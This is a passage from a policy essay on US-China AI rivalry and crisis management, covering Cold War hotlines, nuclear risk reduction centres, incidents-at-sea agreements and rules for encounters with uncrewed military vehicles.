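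The suspicion has some basis. The head of Anthropic called for slower AI development but also urged Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, and China's foreign ministry responded angrily, as ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But Anthropic, which is in open dispute with the Pentagon, does not speak for the American government. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). If Washington planned to use safety rules to slow China down, Trump would more likely have argued for them.

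The terms of any American proposal would show whether Beijing's suspicion is right. The suspicion would look mistaken if Washington offered limits that bound its own companies equally and eased some export controls once China accepted them, but it would be justified if Washington demanded restraint from Chinese developers alone.

### Whether the powers are racing

Qi believes the race is real. Each country fears falling behind, treats the other's new deployments as pressure and spends more in response, so both could "win the race but lose security". Qi considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each government hopes AI will change the balance in its favour, not just preserve the status quo.

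Critics dispute the idea of an AI arms race on several grounds. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI, which has since grown, was too small to count as an arms race, but he thought competition could tempt armed forces to neglect safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questions the evidence behind American talk of a race and warns of the effects of such talk. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but says nobody can win a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He thinks the idea survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories.

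Newer evidence also suggests that leads in AI are short. Zhou reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking. But such rankings compare general-purpose models. A military advantage also depends on sensors, secret data and trained crews, which a rival cannot download, so it might last longer.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. Qi describes how governments behave, and Abiri asks what they can gain by it. On behaviour, Qi has the better case, because both governments treat AI as decisive and measure themselves against each other. But the word "race" does not explain why they compete, and confidence-building measures can help only with the part that comes from fear. Future events could help to separate the motives:

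| Event | If fear drives the programme | If the wish for superiority drives it | If domestic interests drive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival verifiably delays a weapon | Work on a similar weapon slows | Work speeds up to gain a lead | Work continues as before |
| The rival offers an equal limit that both can check | The government accepts | The government refuses if it expects to get ahead | The answer depends on which companies and services would lose |

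Real governments will have mixed motives. The first test also requires a delay that the other side can confirm, since a frightened government would not slow down in response to an announcement alone.

### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that gives little sign that public opinion might restrain such a competition. In January 2026 Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly.

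People in every country surveyed liked the fully autonomous system least, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Trust in the major powers made little difference to support for military AI overall. People who distrusted Russia tended to support it more in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, and so did Americans and Britons who trusted the United States. Trust in China had no clear link with support anywhere, even in Taiwan.

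These links are weak. In Finland, going from the lowest to the highest trust in Russia was associated with a drop in support of about 0.3 points (6 × 0.05). Across all nine countries, going from the lowest to the highest rating of AI's benefits to society was associated with a rise of about 2.7 points (6 × 0.45). The survey cannot show that one opinion caused another. It did not cover Russia, and some respondents in China may have been guarded in their answers.

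Jungherr and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people who saw AI as more dangerous were also slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents may think their own country needs a dangerous technology because its adversaries will have it, while others may consider AI important and so rate both its risks and its benefits highly. If the first explanation is right, a government that publicises the dangers of a rival's AI may increase its own public's demand for AI weapons.

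## Setting up a line of communication

In October 1962 a letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take up to 24 hours to arrive because staff had to translate, encode and transmit it, as the historian Serhii Plokhy explains in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*. On 27 October the Soviet leaders feared an invasion of Cuba and decided not to wait. They broadcast Khrushchev's second letter on Soviet radio, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. This saved hours but made it harder for him to drop his demand about Turkey, because the world had heard it.

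*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct link to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Talks began in 1962 but stalled until after the Cuban missile crisis, and the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963.

### The hotline of 1963

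The hotline carried typed text rather than speech between fixed terminals in Moscow and the Pentagon. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), each government gave the other teleprinters that printed in its own language. Washington therefore received messages in Russian and Moscow received them in English, and the receiving side translated from the sender's exact words. If the cable failed, operators could switch to a radio circuit. Diplomats delivered the coding tapes through the two embassies.

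The negotiators chose text because a telephone call could lead to hasty decisions, angry outbursts and mistranslations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the first test message, on 30 August 1963, used every letter and number key on the machine, and operators then tested the link every day. The tests were meant to find a broken machine before anyone needed it, so their content hardly mattered. The Americans often sent baseball scores and the Russians sent passages from classic literature, the news site this.kiji.is reports.

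The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which came into use in 1978. The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added facsimile machines for sending maps and charts. Since 2008 the hotline has been a secure computer link that carries e-mail.

### Twenty messages in June 1967

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson on 5 June 1967, the day the war began, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* counts 20 messages by the time the war ended.

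In the first exchange, Kosygin's message reached Washington at 7:59 in the morning. Johnson approved his reply at 8:47, operators sent it at 8:57 and Moscow received it at 8:59, according to the notes to the State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Transmission took two minutes of that hour, and people spent the rest translating, discussing, drafting and preparing the reply. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so this exchange would have been too slow to settle a false alarm about a launch.

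On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said that American aircraft were heading to the ship, so that Soviet officers would not think they were joining the war. Kosygin first learned of the attack from this message and passed the information to Egypt. Llewellyn Thompson, the diplomat who had advised Kennedy in 1962, said in an interview recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that this was the right way to use the line.

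Two days earlier, Johnson had used the hotline to propose that both powers support a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and by then his ambassador at the United Nations had accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson recalled that the Americans would probably have agreed to include the withdrawal. The fast link between capitals had not helped Moscow, because Moscow was slow to instruct its own ambassador in New York.

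On 10 June, with Israeli forces advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, "including military" action, if Israel did not stop within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm those words were there. Johnson replied calmly and made no threat, but he moved American warships closer to Syria. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Much of the tension eased when televised UN proceedings showed that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. The hotline had kept the two sides talking long enough to learn this.

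### Why routine messages keep a line usable

A link reserved for leaders is idle most of the time. In 1983 a group started by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would keep watch around the clock, discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. The Soviet delegation wanted a narrower role. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes the resulting agreement of 15 September 1987, under which an office in the State Department and another in the Soviet defence ministry began sending each other notifications required by treaties, such as notice of a missile test. The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in the American centre's first year and later more than 25,000 under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces.

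These centres test the line every two hours, with a person at each end. Operators therefore find a random fault after an hour on average, compared with 12 hours if they tested once a day. Ordinary messages also test the staff. According to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's *NRRC Watch Center*, the American office works in three eight-hour shifts, always has a Russian speaker on duty and follows written procedures. Its staff know what a normal message looks like, and sending one does not alarm anybody, whereas a message on a line that has been silent for ten years might frighten the recipient before anyone has read it.

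This habit proved useful on 11 September 2001. After the terrorist attacks, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, but the military link in the Pentagon was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and that it was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. The scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the officers who watched the radars, and President Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the centre was inside the defence ministry, but Gottemoeller, as a former arms control official, has reason to think well of such offices.

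The centres kept operating after Russia invaded Ukraine, but they carried fewer messages after Russia suspended New START in February 2023. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reported that officials expected Russian notifications to fall below 10 per cent of their 2019 level, while the regular test messages continued. New START was due to expire in February 2026, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) noted that no binding agreement was ready to replace it. China, Russia and the United States plan talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and these may yet create new traffic. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking.

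### The warning centre that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed on 4 June 2000 to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The agreement (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2000) provides for an uninterrupted exchange of data from both countries' early warning systems, to prevent a launch caused by a false warning. The existing centres pass on what a government chooses to announce, but the new one would also have shown Russian officers what American sensors had detected.

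The United States and Russia had already run a temporary joint centre as a trial over the New Year of 2000, when both governments worried that the date change would cause computer failures. The Federation of American Scientists describes the trial as a success, but the permanent centre stalled. In Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, Admiral James Ellis listed cost-sharing and liability among the unresolved issues. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* later described the centre as potentially pathbreaking but non-operational.

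The plan also depended on a degree of trust that legal terms could not have secured. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Russia no longer had a working fleet of warning satellites. American data would therefore have been valuable, but in the worst case Russian officers would have had to take America's word that no American missile was coming. The data would have been more convincing about a rocket from a third country. Even so, the dispute over money and liability did more damage than the question of trust, because it kept the two sides from finding out how much the data would reassure anyone. Extending the temporary centre a few months at a time might have been easier than negotiating a permanent one.

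### The cyber line and the election of 2016

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three ways to communicate about cyber incidents. Technical teams would exchange data on malicious software, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal notices, and a voice line would connect a White House official with one at Russia's Security Council. If an attack appeared to come from the other country, either government could ask about it before retaliating.

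On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Moscow about interfering in it. Obama had already confronted Putin in person in September. The written warning left a record, so Russian officials could not later deny having received it. American officials found no sign that anyone had altered the vote count, but nobody can show that the warning was the reason.

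The cyber line was designed for doubtful cases, but Washington was already sure who was responsible. American intelligence agencies had publicly blamed Russia's leaders three weeks earlier, and Moscow denied the accusation, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up. The line also had little routine traffic to keep it in use. Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained figures from the American centre showing 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022, including those under a wider European arrangement, compared with nearly 12,900 under New START.

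### Who should be at each end, and whether they should speak or write

| People at each end | What they do best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Make decisions that nobody else can, such as restraining an ally | They take time to assemble, and they cannot easily withdraw a threat |
| Military commanders | Explain a movement of forces or keep units apart | They may need political permission to answer |
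| Technical staff | Pass on facts at any hour in an agreed format | They cannot negotiate, and a message may stop at their desks |

For most AI incidents, technical staff should receive the first message, because the first need is for facts such as a vehicle's position and whether anyone ordered its last manoeuvre. Gottemoeller and Zhukov stress that routine notifications are in effect authorised in advance, so nobody has to seek approval for each one. They add that the Chinese government is not used to communication without constant oversight by superiors. A line to Beijing would therefore need a short list of facts that duty officers may send on their own authority, and a written rule about whom they must alert at any hour.

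Text suits these facts better than speech because it leaves a record, gives translators time, and lets several people check it before it goes out. But it can still be misread. In 1967 American operators asked their Soviet colleagues how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviet side wondered whether Johnson was mocking them. Speech is better when two commanders need to separate their forces in minutes, because each can ask a question and hear the answer at once. Simon and Simon also find written messages between leaders a cumbersome way to negotiate. A sensible design would use text for the first report and for anything that amounts to a commitment, with a voice line for local commanders who share a language or have an interpreter ready.

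### What to report and when to answer

A narrow definition of a reportable event keeps each message important. FAS's *Hotline* quotes the American view in 1963 that the link should generally be kept for emergencies moving too fast for normal consultation. A broad definition keeps staff in practice by producing routine messages, but staff may miss an urgent message among trivial ones. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoid this problem by using a different format for each kind of message, so that a special message stands out.

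The AI incident channel of September 2026 needs a definition of an incident that does not require proving AI was at fault, which could take weeks. The definition could be based on what happened. For example, a state might have to report, within an hour of noticing, any uncrewed vehicle that leaves its assigned area and approaches the other side's forces. This would also cover failures unrelated to AI, such as a broken rudder, but a rival would want to know about those too.

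The 1963 memorandum requires each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require a reply. A government that does not yet know the facts is therefore under no pressure to invent them. But the sender cannot tell whether silence means confusion, indifference or preparation for an attack. A compromise is to set separate deadlines for acknowledging a message and answering it. The duty officer could have ten minutes to acknowledge it, and the government two hours to make a first statement, even if only to say that an inquiry has begun. If either deadline were missed, the sender would know that something was wrong, though not what.

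### Proving that a message is genuine

Encryption alone does not prove that a message is genuine. In a simple version of the system the early hotline used, a tape of random numbers shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet, and the receiver uses an identical tape to shift the letters back. An eavesdropper cannot read the message without the tape. But an attacker who controls the cable and correctly guesses that the message reads WE ARE NOT ATTACKING can alter it without the tape. If the attacker moves the coded letter for the T in NOT three places further along the alphabet, the receiver decodes WE ARE NOW ATTACKING.

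Modern systems prevent this with an authentication code, a short string calculated from the whole message and a secret key that only the two sides have. If anyone changes a letter, the code no longer matches. With a code of 128 binary digits, a forger's guess has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. The two sides still have to exchange keys safely, ideally in person during a calm period.

The code identifies the machine that sent the message, but not the person typing. A familiar voice or face used to help identify the person, but AI can now imitate both well enough to deceive people who know the speaker. A video call between leaders should therefore run over the authenticated link and not replace it. Each government could also require two officers to approve every outgoing message with separate keys, which slows it slightly but makes it harder for one intruder or disloyal official to send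 a false one. These steps don't prevent a government from lying in an authenticated message.

### When someone attacks the line itself

Communications are an early target in war. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) quotes Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, who pointed out in 1987 that the Washington-Moscow hotline could work in a nuclear war only if both sides spared the capitals. It also quotes Paul Bracken of Yale, who warned that armed forces plan to attack enemy communications without considering how this might escalate the war.

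Designers have three main ways to deal with the risk that the line will fail. They can add backups, as the American centre has done with two reserve sites and both satellite and undersea connections. The rivals can promise not to attack the line, which is easy to do and gives each a reason to hesitate, but a commander may not know which cable carries it. They can also agree on what to do when the line fails, such as sending a message through an embassy or a third country and treating the silence as a fault until there is other evidence of attack. This third measure deserves more attention than it gets, because every system can fail, and a failure in a crisis will look deliberate.

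CATALINK is the most developed proposal for a tougher system. It grew out of workshops at Stanford University in 2019, and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, now runs it. Its *About CATALINK* describes three parts. A leader types a message on a simple device called the Puck, a second device called the Broker chooses a route, and an always-on radio network called ROCCS relays the message over several frequencies if ordinary networks fail. Two leaders can communicate only after their governments have exchanged keys in person. The code is public, and each government would build its own equipment from parts it trusts, so none would have to accept a rival's machine. Several leaders could also share one conversation, which a two-country hotline does not allow.

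Switzerland and Germany have promised support through 2027, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. But the institute's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) still lists technical development and the search for diplomatic backing as the next tasks, and the system needs most nuclear-armed states to take part to become a global hotline. It would be most useful in a war that had damaged ordinary networks. In most less severe crises, those networks would probably still work, and the delay would come from the people using them.

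### How a line fails

A working line is useless if one side refuses to answer. North and South Korea have 33 telephone lines between them, but North Korea left them unanswered for almost two years from February 2016, after the South closed their joint factory park. Beijing has also left American calls unanswered. A government may stay silent because its officials have no instructions, or because it wants to punish the caller. Regular tests help with the first problem, but they help with the second only if the line also gives the government something it wants, such as notice of the other side's missile launches.

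A message sent over the line can also mislead. Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin sent his first message of 1967 partly to gain time for the Arab armies. He had inspected the hotline before the war and asked how it worked. His message also mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours, which suggests that it was written in advance. But Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may have been badly informed. Recipients should therefore check what they are told. On 10 June, the CIA's director tried to do this by looking for friendly embassies in Damascus that could confirm how far Israel had advanced.

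Finally, a line can become a place for complaints. A single protest, like the warning of 2016, may be worth sending. But if nearly every message is an accusation, the officials receiving them will learn to reply with a standard denial, and they may treat a real accident report the same way. Governments can make accusations through embassies and public statements, so they have little reason to damage the credibility of an incident line with them.

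### What the record can prove about wars avoided

There has been no nuclear war since the hotline opened in 1963, but this says little about whether the hotline worked. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war would have been 1 per cent a year without such lines, and that they halved it. The probability of 63 years without a war would then be

without the lines: 0.99⁶³ ≈ 0.53

with the lines: 0.995⁶³ ≈ 0.73

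Peace was more likely than war whether the lines halved the danger or did nothing, so it is only weak evidence that they helped. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the lines halved the danger at about 58 per cent. The annual risks used here are invented, but any small risk gives a similar result.

Individual messages offer better evidence. Simon and Simon show that after Johnson complained about Soviet press reports that American aircraft had joined the fighting in 1967, the Soviet government checked with its own ships and confirmed that the aircraft had not. The message thus led the government to correct a false belief, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But researchers know of 11 episodes in which the superpowers used the hotline during the Cold War and have ready access to the messages from only this one, and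 governments may be quicker to publish exchanges that went well.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly a centre translates messages and delivers them to the agencies that need them. A government could do this every month without waiting for a crisis. Such a test would have exposed the fault that kept the Norwegian notice from Russia's radar officers, though it would not show what those officers would have done with the notice.

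## Agreeing rules for encounters at sea, in the air and between uncrewed vehicles

A line of communication helps once something has gone wrong, while rules of conduct help earlier, by sparing each crew in an encounter from having to guess whether the other is about to attack. The usual model is the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Its negotiators assumed that every ship would have a captain in command, but a growing number of military vehicles do not.

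### The agreement of 1972

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and its ships began to meet American ones all over the world. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how crews on both sides bumped rival ships, flew low over them, aimed weapons at them and shone searchlights onto their bridges. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes by the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

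The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. According to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, a history by the American naval historian David Winkler, Soviet leaders apparently feared that one of their young, inexperienced officers would do something rash. Both governments therefore wanted to prevent a reckless captain from causing a crisis between them.

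Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says that naval staffs negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. Their hardest dispute was over whether to fix how close a ship or aircraft could come, as the Soviets wanted. The Americans insisted on general standards of conduct, and the Soviets gave way on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Richard Moss notes that Russian officials were still raising it in 2016 and 2017.

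The agreement has five main parts:

- Ships keep "well clear" of each other, and a ship that is watching another does not endanger or embarrass it.
- Neither side simulates attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, launches objects towards its ships, lights up their bridges or performs aerobatics over them.
- Ships use agreed signals when they manoeuvre in sight of each other.
- Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
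- Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on reports of incidents, and the two navies meet every year to review them.

The signals let crews communicate without a common language. In a US Navy instruction cited in FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009), "UY2" means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises, and "ZL3" means that it has received a signal but not understood it. A 1973 protocol added a ban on simulated attacks on non-military ships. The agreement covers only the high seas, and *Maritime Aspects of Arms Control and Security Improvement in the Middle East* (Griffiths, 2000) notes that the negotiators chose "on and over" in the agreement's title to exclude submarines. Eleven other NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

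### The yearly review

At the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Admiral Alekseyev demanded to know where the Soviet delegation's luggage was. The airline had lost it, but his American host, Vice Admiral Weinel, replied on a whim that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took this for candour and told people afterwards that he trusted Weinel completely, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016).

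Later reviews relied on better evidence. Griffiths explains that each navy sends details of an incident before the meeting, so that the other has time to investigate. Officers then review photographs, videos, charts and logs in private, where they can treat a dangerous manoeuvre as a professional error without having to defend the nation's honour. Captains show restraint because they know their admirals will have to answer for what they do.

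The reviews continued even when relations were very bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents around the *Harlan County*, a ship it had sent to watch a Soviet exercise. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that Moscow might then say the agreement had been broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans went to Moscow but skipped the grander social events, and that their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

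In September 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels looking for the wreck. Admiral Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the harassment then stopped. Another American delegate thought the Soviet Navy protected the agreement partly because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

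US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Americans, too, had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained.

### Whether the agreement reduced incidents

The figure most often quoted is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo repeats it from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. Two other accounts make weaker claims. Winkler writes only that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* for the claim that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe. The totals also depend on what counts as an incident. According to Bogart, in another review of Winkler's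 *Incidents at Sea*, the book lists some 250 adversarial encounters, a total that 100 incidents a year would reach in two and a half years.

Even an accurate count would not show that the agreement caused the fall in incidents. Suppose the fleets met 1,000 times in one year and had 100 incidents, then met 400 times in a later year and had 40. Incidents would have fallen by 60 per cent, but the rate would still be one in every ten meetings. Contact may well have declined in the 1970s, as the United States left Vietnam and relations with Moscow improved. Governments also tend to sign such agreements after an unusually bad period, when some improvement is likely anyway. Soviet officers were also gaining experience, which may have reduced incidents.

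The 1980s provide a better test. The abstract of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*, describes several "benign years" followed by changes in American policy that brought the fleets into more contact again. If the earlier calm had come only from fewer meetings or friendlier politics, incidents should have returned to their old level. Yet according to FAS, Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is also useful evidence, because nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

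The agreement therefore probably made each encounter safer, though nobody can say by how much. Nearly all the testimony comes from American officers, and McKinney criticises Winkler for using almost no Russian sources. Soviet captains may have thought the Americans were usually at fault.

### The Black Sea and the agreement of 1989

In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's coastal waters if they do nothing threatening. The 1972 agreement was little help because the ships were not on the high seas. At that summer's review a Soviet admiral called such operations needlessly provocative, and the chief American delegate agreed and advised Washington to back off. In September 1989 the Soviet Union formally accepted the right of passage and, in McKinney's reading,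 the United States quietly stopped demonstrating it in return.

Three months earlier the two countries had signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which extended the idea to armies, air forces and borders. It took effect on 1 January 1990, so some lists date it to that year. It covers four dangers: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, disrupting operations in an agreed "special caution area", and interfering with command networks in a way that could cause harm. Because it protects equipment and command networks, it is in one respect better suited to drones than the 1972 agreement.

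### What the US-China rules lack

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. The American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations. They borrowed the private yearly meeting but left out the signalling system, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days.

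In 2014, navies around the western Pacific adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and the United States and China signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters, adding a supplement on aircraft in 2015. These texts set detailed rules using established signals and radio frequencies, and one provides for a yearly assessment of incidents. On paper, the two countries now have most of what the Americans and Soviets had. But in October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blames American surveillance near its coast.

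Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* calls the existing understandings ambiguous and suggests upgrading them to a binding agreement. The lack of legal force is probably the smallest problem, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have compelled the other to obey their 1972 rules. A bigger problem is that rules between navies do not cover many of the Chinese vessels involved. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag the cable behind the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency halt.

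The United States and China disagree about where foreign forces may operate. China claims the right to prohibit military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the United States rejects the claim. During the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their fleets to sail freely.

Beijing may not want these encounters to feel safe. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that Chinese officials deliberately raise the perceived risk to discourage American operations, and treat military contacts as a reward for better behaviour. China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 and resumed them in 2024. A Chinese planner might reasonably object that a rule making American surveillance safe would also make it permanent. Soviet leaders in 1972, by contrast, had their own reason to want safer encounters,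 because they were worried about their captains.

Pedrozo opposed an agreement with China on the 1972 model. He argued that it would give China's navy a status it had not earned, and that Beijing would use the negotiations to demand minimum distances from its coast. The argument about status is weaker now that China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, but the worry about distances still matters. McKinney suggests applying the 1989 Black Sea bargain to the South China Sea, so that China would acknowledge the right of passage and the United States would tacitly stop demonstrating it. This would address the cause of the dispute, but Washington values surveillance more than the voyages it gave up in the Black Sea.

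### Rules written for captains

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, then collided with it, and the drone was lost. According to Shugart, the fighter's conduct would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Part of the trouble is that the law of the sea defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. Shugart finds that both the 2014 memorandum and the Code for Unplanned Encounters appear to leave out uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders are not to shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it has no rule against blinding an uncrewed boat's cameras or jamming its control link.

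Even if lawyers changed the definition, other problems would remain. "Well clear" and "caution" call for judgement. A captain can work out what they mean in fog or in a crowded strait, but a programmer has to turn them into instructions, often with a number. If one navy chooses 500 metres and the other 2,000, the first navy's boat may follow its program and still look threatening to the second. Software makes it much harder to avoid fixed distances, which the Americans refused in 1972.

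CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, points out that a human officer can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, while an autonomous system follows its programming even when doing so no longer makes sense. Today's AI can interpret broad orders much better than the software of 2021, but a rival cannot tell in advance how it will interpret them.

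### An uncrewed boat approaches a destroyer

If an unarmed 12-metre American boat lost its radio link in the South China Sea, its software might turn it for home at 25 knots with a Chinese destroyer in the way. The gap between them might close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. The international collision regulations require a vessel that has another crossing on its right to keep out of the way. In this scenario the destroyer is on the boat's right, so the boat must keep clear.

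| Time left | What the destroyer's captain knows | What the American operators know | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes (6 nautical miles) | A small, fast vessel is not answering the radio | The link has failed, and they have only the boat's last position | The boat must give way, and the destroyer should hold its course |
| 6 minutes (3 nautical miles) | Nobody is visible on board, and the hull could contain explosives | The boat should be heading home and avoiding other ships | The destroyer may sound five short blasts to show doubt, and may turn away |
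| 2 minutes (1 nautical mile) | The boat has not turned | Nothing new | The destroyer must help to avoid a collision if the boat can no longer do so alone |

The captain does not know whether the boat has detected the destroyer, or whether it has a microphone to pick up the blasts and software to interpret them. The operators do not know why the link failed. The destroyer's own jamming may have caused the failure, in which case the captain is mistaking the effect of Chinese jamming for an American act.

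The collision regulations do not settle whether the captain may shoot. Moss notes that American rules of engagement oblige commanders to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and a Chinese captain probably has similar orders. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive boats only about half as long as this one, so the captain could reasonably fear an attack. Firing on it would also be easier than firing on a crewed boat because nobody would die. The Americans would then learn that China had destroyed an unarmed vessel, and the only record of its last 12 minutes might be in Chinese hands or on the seabed.

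Under the regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre as required shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day. This signal does not fit this boat, which can steer but has nobody to command it to stop.

### Marking vehicles and stating how they will behave

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Its main advantage is that rivals can observe how a vehicle behaves even though they cannot inspect its code. Horowitz and Scharre would like the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state would hurt itself by breaking them. For example, a country could declare that its autonomous vehicles will fire only if fired upon. If every country did the same, no country's vehicles would fire first.

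They also describe how such rules fail. The old law on capturing merchant ships assumed that a warship could safely approach its target. First World War submarines risked destruction if they surfaced to comply, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A promise to shoot second could fail in the same way if firing first wins the battle. The 2024 CNAS report adds that a rival cannot readily verify what a vehicle will do in an emergency, so years of restraint would show only that no such emergency had yet arisen.

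Vehicles could also carry paint, lights or radio beacons that show how autonomous they are. Horowitz and Scharre concede that states would need good reasons to mark them truthfully, and that a trusted but misunderstood marking might be worse than none. According to the 2024 report, it is hard for an outsider even to tell remote control from autonomy. The report favours rules about things the other side can observe, such as position, speed, visible weapons and broadcasts. In the example, the boat's speed and course would have been more useful to the destroyer's captain than a light meaning "autonomous", which would not have shown whether the boat was dangerous.

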